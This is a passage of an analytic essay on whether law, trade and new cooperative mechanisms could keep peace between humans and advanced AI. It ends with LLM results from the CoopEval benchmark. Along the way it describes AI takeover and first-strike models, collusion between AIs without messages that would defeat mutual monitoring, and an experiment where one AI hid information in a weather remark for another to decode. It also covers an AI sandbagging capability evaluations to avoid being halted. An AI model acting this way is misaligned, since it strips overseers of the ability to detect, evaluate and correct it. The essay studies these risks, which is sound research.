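| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

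These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Repeating the game can't help, because an attack ends the relationship. The threat of punishment can't help either, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing left to lose. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court would be left to enforce it against a successful attacker.

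The model depends heavily on the payoff to a lone attacker. If war were so destructive that a lone attacker got less than 3,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace would be an equilibrium even under present law. Barnett's view is close to this. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

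### Why a right not to be harmed may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies to delete their AIs or change their goals without good reason. Under such a law, companies could still make AIs work constantly for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein call this exploitation, and it gives the AIs a choice between obeying and attacking:

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
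| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

When humans are uncooperative and AIs cooperate, the right moves 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs. AIs that expect exploitation now get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so they exploit them. The result is peaceful but odd, because the AIs would have a reason to attack if humans became kinder and left them alone.

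It is also fragile, because the right has to give the AIs more than 1,000, or they would attack, and leave the humans more than 3,000, or they would stop exploiting. Both are possible only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. A lone attacker's payoff of 5,000 is enough, but if that payoff is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma and no right of this kind can produce a peaceful equilibrium.

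Salib and Goldstein also object that the AIs would have little reason to believe the promise. Humans lose whatever the right gives to AIs, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right later. AIs that expected this would attack first. Humans who expected the AIs to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack early, as states have sometimes done when facing a rising rival.

### How trade changes the game

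Trade can benefit both sides. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a court, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but damages for breach of contract can make cheating unprofitable, as in the law merchant model. Unlike a promise not to start a war, this contract is small enough for a court to enforce.

In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked why reputation couldn't do the same job as legal rights. Tacit cooperation supports many purchases that are too small to sue over. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that in larger markets it relies on law in the background. Under present law, an AI's owner could take everything in the AI's digital wallet because the contents legally belong to the owner. A good reputation among customers wouldn't protect the AI. Salib and Goldstein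 would therefore give AIs property rights and the right to sue over deliberate harm, in addition to the right to make contracts.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs choose each round whether to trade or attack. Trading gives each side a payoff of 3 and lets the game continue, while attacking a peaceful partner gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, steady trade has yielded more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed. But if future payoffs are discounted heavily enough, no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994.

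How demanding this is depends on how quickly the two sides gain from trade. If each side gains 3 a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 allows about a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end. If each side gains 3 a year, that chance can be no more than 0.06 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but with real ones too, trade would keep the peace if its expected future value exceeded what an attacker could seize.

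Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 5,100, each side should trade only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the other will. The required confidence falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 9 percent if it is worth 15,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be good evidence that they intended to keep trading.

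A foreseeable end to trade would be a more serious problem. In the three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, both sides cooperate to the end, but only because a player who attacks in the last round loses what it has already earned. If attackers could keep their earnings, they would attack in the last round, and by the backward reasoning described earlier, cooperation would fail in the first two rounds too. Salib and Goldstein say that their main result requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides could predict when AIs will stop needing people, that date could work like a last round.

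### Whether people will have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein's argument fails if humans become useless to AIs. Their main reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, losing $500 of income. An accountant would take twice as long but charges only $300, so the lawyer saves money by hiring her. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do that better itself.

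Whether an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers gains from hiring people depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, hiring people frees chips for finding primes, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

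Comparative advantage also implies little about the size of the gains from trade. If human work became worth a tenth as much in the model, so that each round yielded 0.3, peace would require a discount factor of about 0.99994. AIs might find some use for people but still gain more by taking their land and power plants.

The evidence on trade between human groups is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Yet Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. None of this evidence comes from a relationship in which one side expected to soon have no use for the other's work.

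### Property that everyone has a reason to respect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs to outcompete people at work, leaving people dependent on their savings and on whatever governments could collect by taxing AIs. Both would be worthless if AIs stopped obeying the law, so Patel wants AIs to have a stake in the legal system. He estimates that about a fifth of a six-figure American salary goes to support old people. Workers pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws, though they might do either if the tax were 99 percent. Patel thinks AIs might accept moderate taxes for similar reasons, particularly at first, when humans would own the factories, power stations and computers that AIs need. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners can vote and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas AIs would never benefit from a pension for humans.

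*The case for AI property rights* argues that respect for existing property is a focal point that AIs would have a selfish reason to preserve, even if they didn't need human labour. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a civil war. According to the essay, the main reason they don't is that nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards. Investment and work would fall sharply, as they did after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Similarly, an AI that helped to dispossess humans would have to worry that its own property might be taken next.

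Suppose that humans own 20 percent of all wealth and many equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything from the humans and shared it equally, each would become 25 percent richer. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would favor the seizure unless it created more than a 20 percent chance that the AI would later lose everything too. If humans owned only 1 percent, any chance above 1 percent would deter it. The case for expecting AIs to respect human property therefore gets stronger as the humans' share shrinks, provided that the AIs see the seizure as a precedent for taking property from AIs.

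The essay considers three arrangements that AIs might prefer. In one, a single superintelligent AI owns everything and has no other AI to fear. This could happen if AI research began to accelerate itself and one system pulled far ahead. The essay puts the chance of such runaway progress at 5 to 10 percent, because past progress has relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which couldn't expand fast enough to keep up. It expects AIs to join the economy gradually, since they are brilliant at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. Its examples of these failures come from the start of 2026 and will date quickly, but the argument only requires the unevenness to last long enough for AIs to acquire property of their own.

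In another arrangement, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination have property rights. The essay replies that even fully rational parties struggle to reveal private information and bind themselves to promises, and that AIs can't prove their intentions just by showing each other their code, because neural networks are hard to interpret. It adds that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't rob him. But Amazon can't overpower the police, and part of the dispute is whether AIs could.

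The last possibility is that AIs exclude humans from their agreements because they are human. The essay argues that "AIs against humans" is no more natural a division than alliances that include both, unless humans make it one by denying all AIs rights. Its historical examples are less reassuring. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and signed treaties with the American government, but it still seized their land and moved them to Oklahoma. The essay points out that this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But settlers continued to trust their own property rights, so a majority can sometimes take the property of a clearly identifiable minority without making its own members fear for theirs.

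The focal-point argument and Salib and Goldstein's model also assume different numbers of AIs. The focal-point argument works only if there are many AIs of roughly comparable power, because a lone AI has no other AI to fear. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, so an attacker bears the whole loss from the trade it destroys. Among many AIs, the attacker could keep most of what it seized while the others shared the loss, as in a public goods game. The others would have a reason to stop it, but each might leave that to someone else.

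### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

An AI that can own property could get rich and buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Rights might therefore let an AI that humans could still defeat become too powerful to defeat. Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights make little difference in most cases. Weak AIs would remain under human control with or without them, and an overwhelmingly powerful AI could ignore the rights. For AIs in between, their model predicts an immediate conflict without rights, so at worst the rights postpone it.

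But postponing a conflict can make it worse, as they acknowledge. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning an early war and no chance of winning a later one. If an early war is certain without rights, granting rights lowers the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 percent. If an early war is only 40 percent likely without rights, the risk of defeat is 20 percent, and granting rights lowers it only if the chance of a later war is below 20 percent. The case for granting rights therefore depends on whether conflict under present law is as likely as the model assumes.

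Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human supervision and from investing in weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely and doubt that AIs should have much privacy. Since a small breach might bring an AI much closer to being uncontrollable, they would base penalties on how much the breach helped the AI gain power, even if it had hurt nobody yet. Penalties could deter an AI that had property and future contracts to lose.

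Such penalties work only if courts can find the offender and its assets. Courts would need some form of legal identity for AIs to tell which of many identical copies had signed a contract or broken a rule. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AIs to disclose how they use their computing power and hand over copies of their internal parameters, but AIs may be able to evade that kind of monitoring. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which one AI hid insider information about a company in a remark about the weather, and another AI decoded it.

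Salib and Goldstein suggest a last resort: a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This might hurt AIs much more than people, and it could make an attack less attractive even if it didn't work every time. But the system would have to avoid false alarms, since triggering it by mistake would destroy the trade it was meant to protect.

Companies might not continue building advanced AIs if the AIs could keep their wages. *The case for AI property rights* treats this as an advantage. Companies could recover their costs only by training AIs that wanted to pay them back, which would give them a stronger commercial reason to solve misalignment. But a company that didn't know how to train such AIs might find it cheaper to lobby against AI property rights or to build its AIs in a country without them.

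## The case that existing institutions would fail against advanced AI

Hanson, Barnett, and Salib and Goldstein think that advanced AIs could be better off living under law than fighting. Their critics argue that AIs could make peace among themselves on terms that exclude people, that one AI could attack before anyone could punish it, and that states and markets could stop serving people without anyone breaking a law. If any of these arguments is right, institutions would lose something they need to work.

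### AIs that leave people out

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows more than the other. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for owners to keep managers acting in the owners' interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a combination of their goals. Dai thought this might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, presumably because a purpose-built successor would have no separate interests.

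Dai later used the idea to argue against Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson hopes that robots will use the same law among themselves as with people, which would give them a reason to preserve it. But AIs that could merge wouldn't need law to keep the peace, so Dai concluded that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for AIs would probably be futile. The argument that AIs will respect human property for fear of losing their own would also fail, since a merged AI would have no other AIs to fear.

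Dai also thought merging could work against safety. An AI that lets its owners shut it down or alter it can't easily merge with one that doesn't, because merging would put the second AI's goals under the control of the first AI's owners. If merging gives AIs an advantage, companies that build controllable AIs may fall behind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the legal optimists more broadly in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't sure there will be many AIs of similar ability, since one might pull ahead and dominate the rest. But they argue that even if many AIs respect each other's property, they needn't respect ours. A farmer who takes eggs from his hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief among other farmers, and an AI could likewise take human land without making other AIs fear for theirs.

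Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of building trust that people can't use. AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs can check their honesty, or jointly oversee the construction of a successor. People couldn't safely join such arrangements because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human rule over AIs to a city of humans whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when or how the humans would take over, but they are confident that the mice wouldn't stay in charge.

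The comparison fits the end of the process better than the beginning. People build AIs, and early AIs will depend on people for chips, power and repairs. This gives people some leverage, which mice in a city don't have over humans. Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* to work out how much leverage is enough.

In the model, humans and an AI divide all resources between them. Without human help, the AI would lose some fraction of its output, and people could destroy another fraction if negotiations failed. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two fractions add up to more than the share of resources they need for that.

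Suppose technology lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources, so they need only a tenth of those resources. An AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without human help does better by conceding that tenth. If it would lose only 4 percent, conceding is better only if people could also destroy more than 6 percent of its output. People who can destroy 7 units meet that threshold while the AI produces 100, but not once it produces 1,000.

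This argument concerns one requirement of an effective institution, the ability to impose a loss larger than the gain from defecting. Mohseni allows that a law would protect people who had lost their leverage if it still bound the AI. But only another AI, or a constraint built into the AI itself, could enforce that law, so people would still depend on the goals AIs had been designed to have.

The model assumes that AIs will need people less as they become more capable. That independence alone would not make people worse off than before. Barnett points out that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more land and energy.

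### Alliances without communication

Some writers on AI risk think misaligned AIs could ally against people even if their overseers blocked every message between them. As AIs became better at reasoning, they would tend to reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Each could then predict what the others would do by working out what it would do itself.

Suppose two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating means joining the other AI against the humans who oversee both. If an AI believes there is a probability *q* that the other will make the same choice, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The AIs would leave people out of this cooperation because people reason differently and are therefore harder to predict.

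Institutions could not detect an alliance of this kind in advance, because inspectors would have no messages or payments to find before the AIs acted. It would also defeat plans to have AIs monitor each other, since an AI that expected the others to help it would have no reason to report them.

An old objection to this calculation is that it lets the AI treat its own choice as a guide to the other's, although neither choice causes the other. In standard game theory, defecting leaves an AI better off whatever the other does. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a player facing a near-copy of itself should treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and it isn't obvious which side advanced AIs would take.

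Similar reasoning may not be enough anyway. In the coordination game described earlier, both players prefer G and can still get stuck on B. AIs plotting without messages would have to settle on a moment to act and a division of the gains, even though each might have different information. Suppose a plot needs all of 20 AIs, and each AI thinks that every other one is 95 percent likely to join. If their choices are independent, the chance that the other 19 all join is only 38 percent. (The choices wouldn't be independent if the AIs really did think alike. Then nearly all of them might join, or hardly any.)

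### What could keep AIs apart

The case for merging depends on AIs being able to verify what other AIs want. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that they could. Dai's proposal combines the AIs' utility functions, formulas that score every possible outcome, but an AI built from a neural network may not contain one. AIs may learn as little from reading each other's code as two people would from looking at each other's brain scans.

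Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. But an AI that redesigns itself or helps to build a successor has to be sure that the result will share its goals. Human developers face the same problem and haven't solved it. Until AIs solve it, merging is risky for them, and an AI that is doing well on its own may prefer not to merge.

Colonial history offers evidence for both sides. European powers fought each other for centuries while conquering other continents, so the strong don't automatically unite against the weak. Their rivalry gave local rulers room to bargain, but allying with one power against another had very mixed results and rarely protected them for long. The European powers could also agree when it suited them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they set rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler present.

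People might also belong to one of the AI alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If 100 AIs survive, about ten will probably side with people, and some of the rest may find people useful allies, as large states find small ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people are safer with many AIs than with one. But the friendly ten could still lose to the other 90, and a long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it.

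People's value as allies depends on what they can supply. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Countries that make chips would therefore keep their leverage only by acting as a cartel, and each would be tempted to leave the cartel for a better price. Even if the cartel lasted, the benefits would go to its members, who might not share them with anyone else.

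### When striking first pays

Even a court that can impose a large enough penalty must survive long enough to impose it. The threat of later punishment does not deter a defector who gains a lasting advantage, so an AI that can disable everyone else at once has nothing to fear from it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how likely this is when two AIs develop one after the other.

The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack. Its rival needs some time to prepare a defence, but starts later because it is behind. The attack succeeds if

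attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins 54 days before the rival starts on a defence. Even with no lag, the leader wins if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. Nobody knows these times in advance, so the model can treat them as uncertain. With a typical error of 3 days in the attack time and the lag, and 1 day in the defence time, the attack in the first example succeeds 0.3 percent of the time.

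Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence may well be slower, and they take their evidence from computer security. If a system has 100 equally hard-to-find flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw. If both find all 100, the defender can fix every one. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides spend little, but it may shift to defenders as spending grows.

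The leader's decision to attack also depends on what it could lose. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack leaves it with 50, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, the chance has to be above 60 percent. If a failed attack leaves it with 60, the same as peace, any chance of success is enough. So institutions can discourage a first strike by punishing failed attacks, even if they could never punish a successful one.

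More rivals also make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat them all. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of beating each one, it has a 59 percent chance of beating all five and a 35 percent chance of beating all ten. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to prepare a defence first, since a rival may already be preparing to attack.

Security specialists have also described an attacker's dilemma. An attack usually involves many steps, and one mistake can give it away. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of detection, defenders will notice 65 percent of attacks before they are complete. A plot with more participants has more chances to leak, and defenders can keep attackers uncertain by hiding how much they can detect. In 2007 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed a theory of security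 against "covert adversaries", who are willing to cheat only if they don't expect to be caught.

An attacker's dilemma protects people only if detection comes soon enough. If defenders need three steps' notice to stop the attack, they must detect it within the first seven steps, and their chance of doing so falls to 52 percent. An AI might give defenders even less notice by using a weapon nobody has seen, or it might survive retaliation by hiding copies of itself. The ability to act in time is therefore the requirement most at risk.

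Defenders may also have trouble judging how dangerous an AI has become. Mohseni considers a case where people evaluate an AI and halt it if they find it highly capable. If a capable AI would lose 100 units of value by being halted, and the evaluators notice concealment half the time, it gains by underperforming whenever doing so loses it less than 50 units. An aligned AI that valued continuing would have the same reason to hide its ability, so concealment wouldn't show that an AI was misaligned. Mohseni recommends against halting an AI based on its capability alone.

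*The Polarity Problem* leaves out much of what might prevent a first strike. In its model, the AIs meet only once and don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by pointing out that the leading AI could accept concessions from its rival and attack anyway. They acknowledge that it might keep its word if it had a lot to gain from trade, which is the hope behind Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They also didn't design the model for a war between AIs and people, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. An AI trying to overthrow a government would have to deal with armies, power grids and millions of people in different places, which would probably take much longer than breaking into a rival's computers.

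### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the army and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Markets also serve people partly because they rely on them as workers and consumers. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP.

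Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace people in almost every role, which would remove the state's reason to look after them. Suppose a government could save 10 a year by neglecting its citizens, but they would respond by withholding work and taxes worth 60 a year. Neglect would leave the government 50 a year worse off. If AIs did most of the work and the citizens' contribution fell to 6, the government would instead gain 4 a year. Because it would gain this every year, being more patient would give it no more reason to treat its citizens well.

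The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which relies on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe such states as less responsive to the public because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state with AI police might go further by predicting and preventing protests. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

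Competition could cause this without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. The process could begin before AIs act on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people want.

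Courts would have trouble identifying a defector to punish, and there may not be one, because each company that replaces its staff and each ministry that automates its offices is obeying the law. Enforcement could also fail among the AIs themselves. Suppose AIs that care about people leave them a tenth of the resources, while selfish AIs keep everything and so multiply faster. In Mohseni's model, if monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 40 percent of what they own, the average penalty is 20 percent and the selfish AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, fewer of them do their job as selfish AIs spread. Once selfish AIs make up more than half of the population, the penalty is too small to stop them from taking over.

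### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may fail to make the state tax and regulate AI companies before things go that far, because the companies can also influence voters and the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with much more money. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit adds that specialists tend to assume another field will solve the problem. Some count on the state to control the economy and others count on culture to control the state, but the economy, the state and culture would all come to need people less at the same time.

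The researcher Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own companies, land and computers. Income from AI labour would therefore go to human owners by default, and if AIs did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax. Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a small group. He doesn't see why the members of that group would lose power too, as long as their AIs were honest and did what they wanted. The leaders of a few states and AI companies, who could number in the dozens, would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with AI advisers to warn them where competition was leading. If developers solve alignment, Davidson thinks everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or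 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that *nobody* would stay in control. A few dozen leaders who deal with each other regularly are well placed to sustain tacit cooperation, provided they can see what the others are doing. Their cooperation would offer much less to everyone else. The petrol chains in Perth cooperated in a way that harmed drivers, and these leaders could likewise harm billions of people whose work and votes they no longer needed.

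Legal ownership may not guarantee control either. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. The owners of companies run by AIs could end up in a similar position. However, English kings noticed when they were losing power. One was executed after a civil war and another was deposed in a revolution, which suggests that powerful people fight back when somebody tries to take their power.

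Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes that objection to the whole theory. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and people's ability to change course when they see what is happening. He expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming. Davidson also thinks a gradual decline would leave time to understand the problem and respond.

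*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the theory assumes that states and markets serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less protection to lose but are also less able to respond as Davidson and Jedlička expect.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, which makes a smooth and unnoticed slide unlikely. But resistance doesn't always succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a tax revolt works because the government needs the money. Both would weaken as AIs took over the work, so people who waited until the harm was obvious might find they had little left to withhold.

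## The case for new institutions built for AI agents

The arguments so far have been about whether the institutions people built to govern each other, such as courts, markets and states, would also work on AIs. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit all of them, think software agents need institutions of their own and make new kinds of institution possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that an AI may have to deal with a copy of itself, read another agent's code before deciding how to treat it, or act without knowing whether it is in a simulation. People almost never face such situations, so game theorists have had little reason to study them.

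Conitzer and Oesterheld also argue that building each AI well isn't enough. Suppose two AIs jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each AI's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An AI that drops to 6 gets 10 and leaves the other with 6, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. With more quality levels, the same thing happens even if the bonus is tiny, so two AIs whose goals almost exactly match their users' goals can still provide the worst possible service.

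Repeated interaction might prevent this, but it can't help agents that meet only once, and it can fail abruptly. In a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer, players hear about defections through a social network. As conditions gradually change, the set of players who can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one.

### Four mechanisms for the prisoner's dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms that could lead selfish agents to cooperate: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. None removes an agent's original options or adds to the total payoff. Each can be worked out for the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

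Under repetition, the same two players keep meeting, and the grim trigger sustains cooperation at discount factors of 0.5 or more. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can look up a new partner's history. Suppose they cooperate with partners in good standing and defect on the rest, and a player loses good standing only by defecting on a partner in good standing. A defector then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is again 0.5. Players also have to know what their partners' earlier partners had done, for the same reason as with human records.

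A mediator is a third party that chooses the action of any player who delegates to it, following a plan everyone can read in advance. A suitable plan here is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
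| **A defects directly** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does at least as well by delegating as by choosing for itself, whatever B does. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing for itself. A has to trust the mediator, but it doesn't have to trust B or be patient.

A contract here is a set of payments between the players that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who cooperates collects an amount *t* from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 − *t* instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, so *t* must be at least 2 to remove the gain from defecting. If *t* is above 2, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. At 2.5, a defector and the cooperator it exploits end up with 2.5 each. The court fine in the earlier example had the same effect on the defector, but here the money goes to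 the victim.

Both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. In 2005 the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that players who can only commit to payments separately, without each other's consent, won't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about all four mechanisms that applies to any game in which the players each choose once, at the same time. Suppose the game has a Nash equilibrium (the equilibrium defined earlier) and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. With any of the four mechanisms added, the new game has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the preferred outcome. Repetition and reputation achieve this only if the discount factor is high enough, while mediators and contracts work whatever the discount factor. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning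 the players would still have no reason to depart from it after an unexpected move, so the threats in it are credible.

The proof uses a version of the grim trigger for each mechanism. The players follow a plan that leads to the preferred outcome, and if anything goes wrong, they return to the Nash equilibrium. For example, if the vote selects an unsuitable mediator, nobody delegates and everyone defects.

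Like the folk theorem, this result shows that cooperation is possible, not that the players will achieve it. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone defects and rejects every contract. The reputation result also requires complete records, including those of a partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for players who see only what happened in a partner's own games, and in that case the threats may not be credible.

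### How language models used the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether LLM agents would reach the cooperative equilibrium, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All date from 2025 or earlier. The models played each other in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

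The four social dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The traveler's dilemma has the same structure as the example of the two AIs that provide a service. With repetition and reputation, the discount factor was 0.8 and agents could see the last three rounds. With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

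The table puts average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defected and 100 that everyone cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
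| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts and mediators did best largely because one good proposal was enough for everyone. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. Agents accepted the winning contracts even more often, and then had an easy choice. In the public goods game, for example, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediators did less well than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

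Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents also found these mechanisms easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. But an agent that reads a partner's history has to predict what the partner will do next. This seems plausible, though Tewolde warns that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, and other versions might rank differently.

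Some of the results behind the averages were also very unequal. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player would have earned under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a contract can produce cooperation and still leave one party worse off than before. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

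Repetition sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but was much less effective in the other two games. Cooperation also dropped sharply when partners changed every round, even though agents could look up each other's records. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Fuller records, which the theorem calls for, reduced cooperation further. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds and, contrary to the theory, when future rounds were less likely.

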